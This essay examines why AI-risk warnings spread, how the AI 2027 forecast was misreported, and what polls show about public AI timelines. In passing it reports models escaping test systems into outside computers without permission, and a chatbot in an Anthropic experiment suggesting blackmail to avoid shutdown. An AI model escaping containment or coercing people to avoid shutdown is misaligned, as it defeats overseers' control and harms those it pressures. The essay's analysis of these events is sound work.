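Recent events may have prepared people more directly than worry about electricity bills, which has little to do with extinction. In the summer of 2026, Fortune reported, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped from closed testing systems and got into outside computers without permission. Someone who had read those stories could picture AI escaping human control much more easily than someone reading Leike's post in 2024. But the employees' letter also followed OpenAI's incident, so the news alone was not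 enough to make a warning spread widely.

Politicians from both sides responded quickly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg dates these reactions to roughly the first 48 hours, by which time the post had most of its views. They were more likely a result of its fame than a cause. paddo points out that Sanders was already drafting the bill.

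Coxon's professional standing explains even less. The AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Leike had led the relevant work at OpenAI. Coxon was junior by comparison. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, and had only recently joined Anthropic. Estimates of his time there range from six weeks to four months, but if he arrived in July, as paddo also says, it was ten weeks at most. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". That reply had 20,300 views when Osterhout copied it, about one for every 8,300 views of Coxon's post.

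Coxon did have another sort of credibility, because he gave up stock options when he quit. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that Coxon left two months before he would have received them. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, although he could still be wrong about AI. It is less likely to explain the post's early spread, since he gave the detail in an interview with Axios and most people scrolling past the post probably didn't know it.

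The wording looks more important. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but an outsider could have taken Leike's complaint about "shiny products" for a dispute inside one company. Sharma's "the world is in peril" is alarming but vague, whereas Coxon told readers who was endangering them and how soon they might die. Readers also didn't need to know the earlier history to follow him. The commentator Doyle was surprised by how few people had already heard the warnings from Hinton and Leike.

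The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives a more direct example of the effect one word can have. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video got 10 million views. This is a cleaner comparison than any between resignations, because the video, presenter and channel stayed the same. But it is one account from the person who made the change, the video might have taken off for some other reason, and people seldom report title changes that made no difference.

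A warning's subject is a poor predictor of how far it spreads. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses. Yet Coxon's post about extinction got twice as many views as Shumer's essay about jobs.

### What did X's ranking contribute?

When X's software selects posts for people's feeds, it favors those it predicts people will like, repost or reply to. A post that gets a strong response in its first minutes can therefore reach more people, who respond in turn. Lichtenberg suggests that something as mundane as the timing of the algorithm, or which accounts shared a post first, could explain why one post became a huge success when an earlier post with the same content did not.

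The repost counts give a rough sense of how much this might matter. Coxon's post had about 33 times as many reposts as Sharma's (164,000 against 5,000) but 169 times as many views. That is about 1,030 views per repost for Coxon and 200 for Sharma. So people who saw Coxon's post were less likely to repost it, and something other than the number of reposts must account for the remaining factor of five. X may have shown the post to more people without anyone reposting it, or accounts with more followers may have shared it. The repost rate also tends to fall as a post moves beyond the people most interested in its subject, so the factor of five doesn't measure the effect of X's ranking. Only X could measure that, by checking where the views came from.

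Coxon's thread had a good start. Eighteen minutes before it appeared, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him. Within 15 minutes of the thread appearing, three accounts that cover AI policy had shared it with comments. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, wrote of an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicize the resignation. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had belonged to a network worried about AI long before he worked on it, and that the network knew how to get press attention. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, has directed a lot of money towards AI risk. Goertzel himself describes some of his evidence about funding as online gossip.

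Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere, and paddo replies that anyone who leaves a job with a message to deliver will brief a journalist first. Planning may well have helped get the post promoted by X's software, but it can't be the whole explanation, because professional campaigners plan launches all the time and almost never get 100 million views. The podcast interview that helped launch *AI 2027* drew a tiny fraction of that.

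### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls "a less comfortable explanation", the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described it in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) as a process in which a claim becomes more believable because people keep hearing it, and people keep hearing it because it has become more believable. It begins with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. That ease depends on what other people are talking about, so talk about a claim can start a cascade.

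Suppose Ames believes a waste dump is dangerous and says so. Barr has doubts but knows little about the dump, so he accepts Ames's view. Cotton would have laughed at Ames alone but takes the two of them seriously. Douglas notices that all three are alarmed and agrees without thinking further. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends believe it is dangerous, and he decides they can't all be wrong. Five people now hold the belief, but only Ames may have had any evidence for it. This part of the process is called an information cascade.

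It works only if people need different amounts of persuading. If all five needed the same amount, they would change their minds together or not at all. Because they differ, each person who changes their mind can help persuade the next most skeptical one.

Kuran and Sunstein add reputation as a second motive. Someone who privately thinks the dump is safe may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid looking stupid or heartless. The next person can't tell that this alarm is pretended and counts one more believer. As the alarm spreads, people hear fewer doubts, and some of the remaining doubters begin to wonder what they have missed. Kuran and Sunstein call this an "unavailability cascade".

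Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State next to a site where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 newspapers reported residents' fears, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized protests that kept the story in the news. Officials who might have urged calm were facing elections. The government moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites across the country, with $1.6 billion for the first five years. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site was a significant danger to anyone.

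Barr forms a belief about the dump by looking at Ames rather than at soil samples, and would have reached the same belief whether or not the dump was safe. A cascade can therefore spread a true claim as readily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein thought that cascades often do good by drawing public attention to a real problem that had been ignored. So the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think his warning more or less accurate than Sharma's.

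This symmetry has a limit. Kuran and Sunstein say that people with their own reliable information can resist a cascade, so a false claim should have more trouble spreading where the audience can check it. Most people can tell whether their tap water is brown, but they can't check whether superintelligence would kill them, so they have little protection against either false warnings or false reassurance about it.

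Whether or not Coxon set off an availability cascade, his colleagues at least don't fit the story of Ames and Barr, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton study these dangers for a living and did not rely on Coxon for their views. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press in order to "sound sensible". If he was right, concern for their reputations had led them to understate their fears, and his post made it easier for people to say what they already believed. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade. Kuran and Sunstein describe something similar with global warming, where people who privately think the problem is serious stay silent because others treat those who talk about it as fanatics.

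That makes the colleagues' replies more informative than Entin's opinion of the dump, but they shouldn't count as three independent judgments, because people who work together on the same problem learn from each other. Kuran and Sunstein make this point about an anti-nuclear activist who is passionately convinced partly because all her friends are.

A cascade is more plausible among the wider audience. Someone with no knowledge of AI who saw 791,000 likes and several experts agreeing had the same reason as Douglas to go along. But a view count doesn't show whether people did, and critics such as Goertzel and Torres were still publishing their doubts one and two weeks later, which we wouldn't expect in an unavailability cascade.

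Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs, who try to start cascades, "availability entrepreneurs", without meaning to accuse them of lying. Many such people, perhaps most, believe in the danger they publicize, and some perform a public service. Coxon, Shumer and the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* may fit this definition.

### Paying for an audience

Campaigners can pay creators who already have an audience instead of hoping a post goes viral. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, got 1.8 million.

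A sponsor like ControlAI pays to have its subject covered on a channel whose subscribers already trust the presenter and whose videos YouTube already recommends, advantages that a new channel lacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't give the price of the collaborations, so their cost per view can't be compared with that of the 80,000 Hours film. The collaborations were also presumably among ControlAI's successes, and other sponsored videos may have done worse.

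Other groups train or fund creators. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media program in 2025 and, according to its website, plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, California, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work counted, as did videos about extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She mostly talks about AI and jobs, and thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

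Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told fellows that terms like "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He has had more success saying "I think we might all die" to people in bars and airports.

A sponsored video is poor evidence of what its presenter thinks. Green made the sponsored episode, but told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and on his personal channel he had interviewed, without payment, both critics of AI hype and a co-author of a book that predicts extinction.

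Payment does not prove insincerity either. Sponsors look for people who are already interested, and a creator who has worried about AI for years may take a grant because making videos costs money. Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to work on the problem, long before anyone was recruiting influencers for it. Finding out whether payment changed what a creator said would require comparing their sponsored videos with what they said before being paid. Green's unsponsored interviews partly allow this comparison.

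Sponsorship can make viewers overcount independent opinions. Kuran and Sunstein noticed that television audiences often mistook material supplied by pressure groups for the findings of disinterested reporters. Someone whose three favorite channels all cover the dangers of AI in one month might reasonably conclude that three people separately decided the topic was important. But if the same nonprofit paid for all three videos, they are mainly evidence that the nonprofit considers the topic important.

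## What happens to a forecast when it is retold or revised?

In November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed in a post on X that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. He wrote that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now "a bit longer still". He said his usual answer was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". According to the AI Futures Project's record of his forecasts, his median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, so his estimate had moved about two years later.

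Others saw a bigger retreat. The Marketing AI Institute told business readers that some skeptics were claiming victory. Among them was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, who had argued from the start that the scenario's disaster would not happen by 2027. Claiming victory was premature because 2027 had not begun. As Lifland pointed out at the time, a forecaster who moves a median from 2028 to 2030 may still think 2027 quite possible.

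One reader had warned the team that some people would treat any lengthening of the timeline as proof that the team had abandoned its prediction. The reader also thought that being open about the change would earn ordinary people's trust in the long run, and suggested a five-word announcement: nearly unchanged, 2028 not 2027. The team shared the worry but did not want to rename the scenario, because that seemed too drastic a way to repeat something it had said from the beginning.

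### The new model in the newspapers

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model to replace the one behind *AI 2027*. It said the new model predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the difference came from a new way of calculating how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and less came from new evidence about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland each ran the model with their own estimates and then adjusted the result. Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively felt that coding would be fully automated within five years, but that he was mostly going with the model.

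The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034 but described the change as "about a three-year delay", which would move a 2027 date only to 2030. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (Sheridan, 2026), in the business magazine Inc, said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. The Daily Mirror and the Washington Post also ran stories.

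The AI Futures Project responded with a blog post that listed three errors and the outlets that had made them:

| Error | Guardian | Independent | Inc | Daily Mirror | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implying that the authors were confident about 2027 | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's median-based date | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Taking the website's default forecast for Kokotajlo's | yes | yes | | yes | yes |

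Sheridan's article is the clearest case of the first error. Sheridan also gets the story wrong, since the deaths come in 2030 and in only one of the two endings. The complaint is less fair to the Guardian, which did say that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. But it said so in the middle of an article whose headline was about an expert delaying the destruction of humanity.

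The second error makes a forecast seem delayed when it hasn't changed, since a forecaster can hold a modal year of 2027 and a later median at the same time. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with the newer median from Kokotajlo's post on X. This was a smaller mistake, because it made a change of about two years look like one of three.

The third error came from the model's website. Its default display used Lifland's estimates, as stated in a note at the top left, but reporters took the result for Kokotajlo's view. It was not quite Lifland's view either, because the display came from a single run with every input set to its median, which can differ from the median of many runs. Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each step is one year, so a run with median inputs finishes in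 two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and the median for the whole project is six years. Something similar seems to have happened with 2034, since Lifland's notes imply that the model's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a lower bar than superintelligence, was about mid-2036.

The list of errors is incomplete. It doesn't attribute the third error to Inc, although Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034. It also omits the Independent's mistake of quoting Kokotajlo's November post as an explanation of the new model, which the group did not publish until the end of December. The Independent did include the words "around 2030", but the Guardian's quotation stops just before them and so omits the only date in the post that was Kokotajlo's current forecast.

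On coding, though, the reporters were more accurate than the authors' complaints suggest. The old model's medians for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than AC, were 2027 and 2028, and the new model's median was 2032. "Early 2030s, as opposed to 2027" is a fair summary of how the model changed, but not of Kokotajlo's view, since his own median for AC was late 2029.

### How much of the delay was a change of mind?

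The authors' records make it possible to redo the newspapers' comparison using the same person, milestone and statistic on both dates.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the press, ending in superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

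The differences treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, which is how Lifland drew the group's graph.

Kokotajlo's change of mind accounts for only about two and a half of the seven years of reported delay, or about 35%. Another year comes from starting at the modal year instead of his median. The remaining three and a half years are the gap between his new AGI median and the 2034 date on the website, which used Lifland's estimates, a different statistic and a later milestone. The published figures don't show how much each of those differences contributed. For Lifland, a change of mind accounts for half of the reported delay.

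Much of the shift in the forecast came from rebuilding the model rather than from slow AI progress. A few weeks later, the forecasters measured the pace of AI separately in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, and the events of late 2027 would happen in mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%, which would move those events to around the end of 2028. Both dates are much closer to 2027 than to 2034, but they are not the forecasters' predictions, because they leave out the further delay expected from slower growth in computing power and staff.

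### Copies of copies

Other sites soon rewrote the story. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), dated January 7, said the authors were "backpedaling" and described 2027 as having been "only a central estimate", although the central estimates were later than 2027. The article quotes the same three outside experts as the Guardian, in the same order, but with different wording. In the Guardian, the risk expert Malcolm Murray speaks of "the enormous inertia in the real world", while eWeek quotes him as saying, "There's enormous inertia in society." Most likely, someone paraphrased the Guardian and kept the quotation marks.

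The Guardian said that in one ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills all humans "by mid-2030". TechCentral.ie mistakenly wrote "by the mid-2030s", which is about five years later.

These articles draw on one another, so finding 2034 in several of them does not mean that several people checked it. The outlets also had different reasons for getting it wrong. A newspaper may want a striking headline about an expert retracting a prophecy, but sympathetic writers made similar mistakes. Rodriguez wrote in the introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo that his median for superintelligence was 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. That median was actually for AGI, and he held it until January 2025, then moved it to 2028 in February, two months before the launch.

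Mowshowitz, who had seen the scenario before publication, made a related error in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. He wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo corrected this and quoted a front-page footnote. According to the footnote, the team's median was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and the scenario showed something like the team's mode. The footnote didn't include a year for the median.

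### The authors' part in it

Hurried reporters were only partly to blame, since even a close follower of the project could misremember this. The year in the title was the only date most people saw. In its list of errors, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the right comparison was "tricky", because it had not shown its old medians or its new modal year prominently. Lifland was still vague about the distinction in August 2026, when he said on AXRP that the team had written down what it thought most likely and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

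The authors also misrepresented their own model. Before the launch, they had built a model of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They then shared a graph on X that showed the time horizon rising along a curve to superhuman coding in March 2027. In mid-2025 a critic who writes as titotal objected that the model did not produce this curve. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph did not closely represent a typical run of the model, even among runs that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. He apologised, promised to correct the graph and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

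The graph mattered because a smooth curve looks like a measured trend that someone has simply extended, but the model depended on much more than that. Lifland had given a 45% chance that growth in the time horizon would be superexponential, meaning that each doubling would take less time than the last. If the next doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings, however many there are, fit into five years (6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months), and after that AI can do tasks of any length. If each takes only 5% less time, they need ten years. Nobody has measured which percentage is right, or whether doublings will keep getting shorter at all.

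titotal therefore thought the model had very little empirical support. Lifland answered that no one could test every part of it without leaving out factors that obviously matter, and that even someone who ruled out superexponential growth should give superhuman coding by the end of 2027 more than a 10% chance. He still considered it the best timelines model available and challenged others to build a better one. That is a reasonable defence of using the model. It doesn't help a person who saw only the graph, and being the best available model is compatible with being a bad one.

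In the discussion that followed, one reader said that when clever people with good records find curves to fit their intuitions, their forecast is a different kind of evidence from a plain extension of existing trends. This reader had always relied mainly on the forecasters' judgment and little on the technical analysis, but felt that the publicity had blurred the difference. Another thought the model had only ever been a check that the story was consistent with known trends. On either view, the curve deserved less weight than it seemed to.

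Lifland agreed that a disclaimer about the guesswork might have been wise. He had hesitated to add one because he feared people unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted this might be a rationalisation. He also apologised for updating the model without announcing it. Its medians for superhuman coding had already moved to 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. At first he doubted titotal's points would shift the team's overall forecast much, then added that they might. In July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason.

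### Did the corrections help?

The team's note about its modal year was on the *AI 2027* website before any of the January articles appeared. It may have had some effect, since the Guardian and the Independent both described 2027 as the "most likely" year, the same words as in the note. But both papers still mistakenly compared that year with a date of a different kind.

The post about the newspapers' mistakes defined the modal year and the median, showed the old and new forecasts together, and gave a dated history of each man's AGI median with links to the original statements. The team also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates. This prevents the confusion that occurred in January, but a visitor can now mistake Kokotajlo's view for the whole group's.

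The AI Futures Project wrote to the contact address of every publication. In a comment under the post, it reported that only one had answered, and that this one denied anything was wrong with its article. Another commenter advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors. A reader of the post on the group's own blog called it "super helpful", but people who read a forecaster's blog were not the ones most likely to be misled. Someone else there recommended a standard vocabulary for probability, like the fixed scales that intelligence analysts use. That might stop people from hearing "most likely" as "almost certain", but it would not help a reporter work out which two dates to compare.

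When forecasts changed again in April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's old and new medians in the second paragraph of its post and defined the milestone in the next sentence. This time the forecasts had become shorter, and the post's subtitle was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" That change answers the charge of backpedalling better than any footnote, because people who are quietly giving up on a failed prediction don't usually move back towards it three months later.

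The old error persisted after these changes. On October 12, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported as news that in January Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034. The Guardian had not called either date a median, or said that 2034 was for AGI. In Voss's version, a careless comparison had become a false statement about a statistic, nine months after the authors published the right figures. By August, Kokotajlo was already giving a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

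Four weeks after Voss's article, Lifland and colleagues published their next forecast, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post gives ranges and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but its title gives one year and no probability. The words "After All" also fit the newspapers' story that the group had once been sure of 2027 and then given it up.

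## How do public audiences react to short timelines?

In a poll in autumn 2025, 49% of American adults expected AI as capable as skilled human experts within two years. The following spring, YouGov asked a different sample to compare AI with professionals at 22 kinds of work, today and in ten years, and got almost the same answers for the two dates. People could therefore cite one of these polls to support either side of the argument over whether the public shares forecasters' short timelines.

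### When do people expect powerful AI?

The autumn figure comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its pollster questioned 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read first. One defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks" and gave seven examples, including diagnosing patients as well as specialist doctors and running a research project without human guidance. Respondents also read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working to build it.

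Respondents then chose "already exists", one of five periods, "never" or "not sure". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) called the 49% a majority, though it is slightly less than half. That figure may also include people who thought such AI already existed. The same share, 49%, expected superhuman AI within five years.

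Many respondents may have had no date in mind until the pollster asked for one. In a 2024 poll by Dupont, Ali and colleagues, *What does the public think about AI?*, 44% of Americans said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. Still, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though the poll's description mentioned that many researchers think this could happen within months or even weeks.

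YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its online panel between March 31 and April 2, 2026. Each person rated AI on 15 kinds of work chosen at random from 22. The table combines the answers "about equal", "somewhat better" and "much better".

| Work | AI at least equals professionals now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
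| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

Across all 22, the average rise over the decade is about four points. Some people may have filled in the second grid much as they had filled in the first. If the answers are taken at face value, though, the two polls may be compatible. Many Americans think AI already matches professionals at some expert work, so two years may seem plenty of time for it to reach "expert level", but they don't expect it to get much better after that. Someone with that view would agree with a forecaster about the date but not about most of what follows, including the intelligence explosion.

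YouGov also asked how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Ten percent said it already was, 44% thought it likely, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% weren't sure. "Eventually" could mean next year or next century, so the answers are weak evidence of when people expect this to happen.

Swedes seem far more dismissive. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Those who said yes then chose one of six periods for when it would happen. 71.6% said it would never happen, and only 5.4% chose "beyond 20 years", although the paper's summary gives that as the Swedish projection for AGI. Among the 28% who expected it, the median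 answer was 11–15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039.

The typical Swede therefore has no timeline for AGI at all, although the summary implies a long one. The question's wording probably explains part of this. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, so anyone who thinks that only a human can do even one job well would answer "no". Fors Connolly and colleagues similarly note that AI researchers gave much later dates when a survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. More of the Swedes (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected AI to do every job as well as people. That would be strange if they thought of superintelligence as a step beyond AGI, as most forecasters do.

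Surveys that leave terms undefined produce very short timelines. In mid-2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, asked 1,099 American adults about three milestones without explaining any of them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing to most researchers, so the three-year gap suggests that many respondents were guessing from the words. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports another five-year median from the same survey project, but for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good or bad experiences.

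The public also had short timelines before ChatGPT. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* combined Americans' answers into a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, when a survey of AI researchers had given 2061. The public can hardly have got that date from the forecasters who now say 2027 or 2030. But the public doesn't always give earlier dates than experts do, since its median date for eight-hour software tasks was later than theirs.

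Americans' expectations of when AI will reach a human level of intelligence barely changed between 2023 and 2024, when Dupont and colleagues asked the same question in both years. In 2023, 56% expected it by the end of the 2030s, and in 2024, 55% did. Yet 51% said in 2024 that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a slight majority saying so in March 2026. People can be surprised by new products without ever having had a date in mind, and they may misremember what they used to expect.

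### Concern, excitement and a very short list of priorities

Quinnipiac's poll of 1,397 adults found 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Days later, YouGov asked people to tick any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and only 47% ticked "concerned" and 16% "excited". The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned", "skeptical" (38%), "curious" (31%), and "hopeful" and "scared" (23% each).

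Polls taken a few days apart put the share of people concerned about AI at four-fifths and at less than half. Public opinion did not change that much in a few days, but the questions had different formats. Someone who is mildly uneasy about AI will choose "somewhat concerned" on a scale, because the alternative is to claim not to be very concerned, but may not tick "concerned" in a list of ten feelings. A headline could accurately quote either figure.

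Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The Sentience Institute found that 71% of Americans supported government regulation to slow AI development, but when it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so some answers must have depended on whether the question asked about support or opposition.

Fear of extinction is common but mostly mild. In YouGov's spring poll, 45% were concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The Future of Life Institute quotes 37% from a YouGov poll in March 2025. An eight-point rise is more than chance would usually produce between two polls of this size. But the Sentience Institute had already found 52% concerned in 2023, using nearly the same wording with a different sample, so these figures aren't good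 evidence of growing alarm at shorter forecasts. Far more people were very concerned about immediate problems, including 63% about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing human jobs.

Other measures have also risen and fallen. Gallup's (2026) annual research with Bentley University found that 39% of Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Forecasts and warnings did not become steadily less popular or less frightening over those three years, and the rise since 2025 could reflect data centers, chatbots in schools or layoffs as easily as forecasts. Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare.

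People also expect AI to affect society more than their own lives. In YouGov's poll, 61% thought it would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought the same about their own life. More people expected the effects on society to be negative (46%) than positive (31%), while expectations for their own lives were nearly even (31% positive, 28% negative).

This may help explain why so few people treat AI as a political priority. *AI 2027* predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. The question, which Gallup (2026) published with its July results, is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents aren't given a list of answers, so they have to think of AI themselves.

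Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September 2026 and below 0.5% in the three months before that. In September, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living. Some people who fear AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that answer, so counting all of them would bring the total to about 2%.

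AI would therefore have to become at least two, and perhaps four, times as prominent for the prediction to come true. The forecast was meant to show how little the public would care, but so far it looks slightly too high. However, Gallup's September interviews began a week before Coxon's post about Anthropic, so they can't fully reflect the reaction to it. The prediction also doesn't specify which of Gallup's monthly polls in 2027 should count.

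### Who is enthusiastic and who isn't?

Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their Swedish respondents into three groups by how similar their answers were. They classified 46.7% as optimists, 42.2% as ambivalent and 11.2% as skeptics.

Nearly all the optimists expected medical breakthroughs, and 60% expected a much better standard of living. Only 11% of them expected superintelligence to escape human control, compared with 65% of the ambivalent group. Most of the ambivalent group also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The skeptics expected few effects of any kind. Only a third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected a better standard of living.

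The researchers sorted people into these groups by their answers about whether each thing would happen, not when, and left out the AGI question. The groups therefore don't show who welcomes, fears or dismisses short timelines. Someone classed as an optimist could think AGI is impossible but be hopeful about cancer drugs. Education was the best predictor of which group someone fell into, with more educated people likelier to be optimists, but it had no significant relationship with the dates people gave.

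Whether people who know more about AI appear more worried depends on how a survey measures knowledge. Bryson Gillette asked its American respondents 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But 46% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI.

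The test can't show that people who really understand AI are afraid of it while people who only think they understand it are not. People got credit for saying that AI could already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which are among the AI safety community's most prominent warnings. Someone could have picked up both the right answers and the worry from several alarming videos. People who work in AI might support its development because they understand it, like it or earn money from it.

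People who used AI a lot were also more likely to rate it above humans in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a July 2026 poll of 1,110 citizens. Overall, 33% of respondents thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring complex reasoning, and 28% thought it was worse. Using AI may have impressed the heavy users, or people who were already impressed may have used it more.

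### What people post and watch

On social media, people choose their own subjects instead of answering a pollster's questions. The largest study of reactions there is *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025). It covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries during the two months after OpenAI launched the chatbot on November 30, 2022. The study classified each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT, identified users' occupations, and estimated how much programming, mathematics and writing each occupation involved.

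People in technical jobs joined the conversation earlier and were more positive, while people whose jobs involved a lot of writing joined later and were more skeptical. The researchers expected this pattern if people judge a new technology by what it may do to their income, since ChatGPT could help a programmer but might replace a copywriter. Users from countries with more individualistic cultures joined earlier but were more negative.

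The conversation became more critical over the two months, mainly because more critical newcomers joined it rather than because early users changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 people post in the first week and 70% are positive, then another 1,000 join later and 40% are positive. The positive share falls from 70% to 55% overall, even though nobody changed their mind.

The same thing could happen when a forecast spreads beyond the AI safety community. Its first readers already follow AI, and the general public arrives later, so a growing number of hostile comments would not show that readers had come to dislike it. Polls like Gallup's avoid this problem because they draw a new sample of the whole population each time. The tweets, however, are reactions to a product that people could try for free, which they can't do with a forecast.

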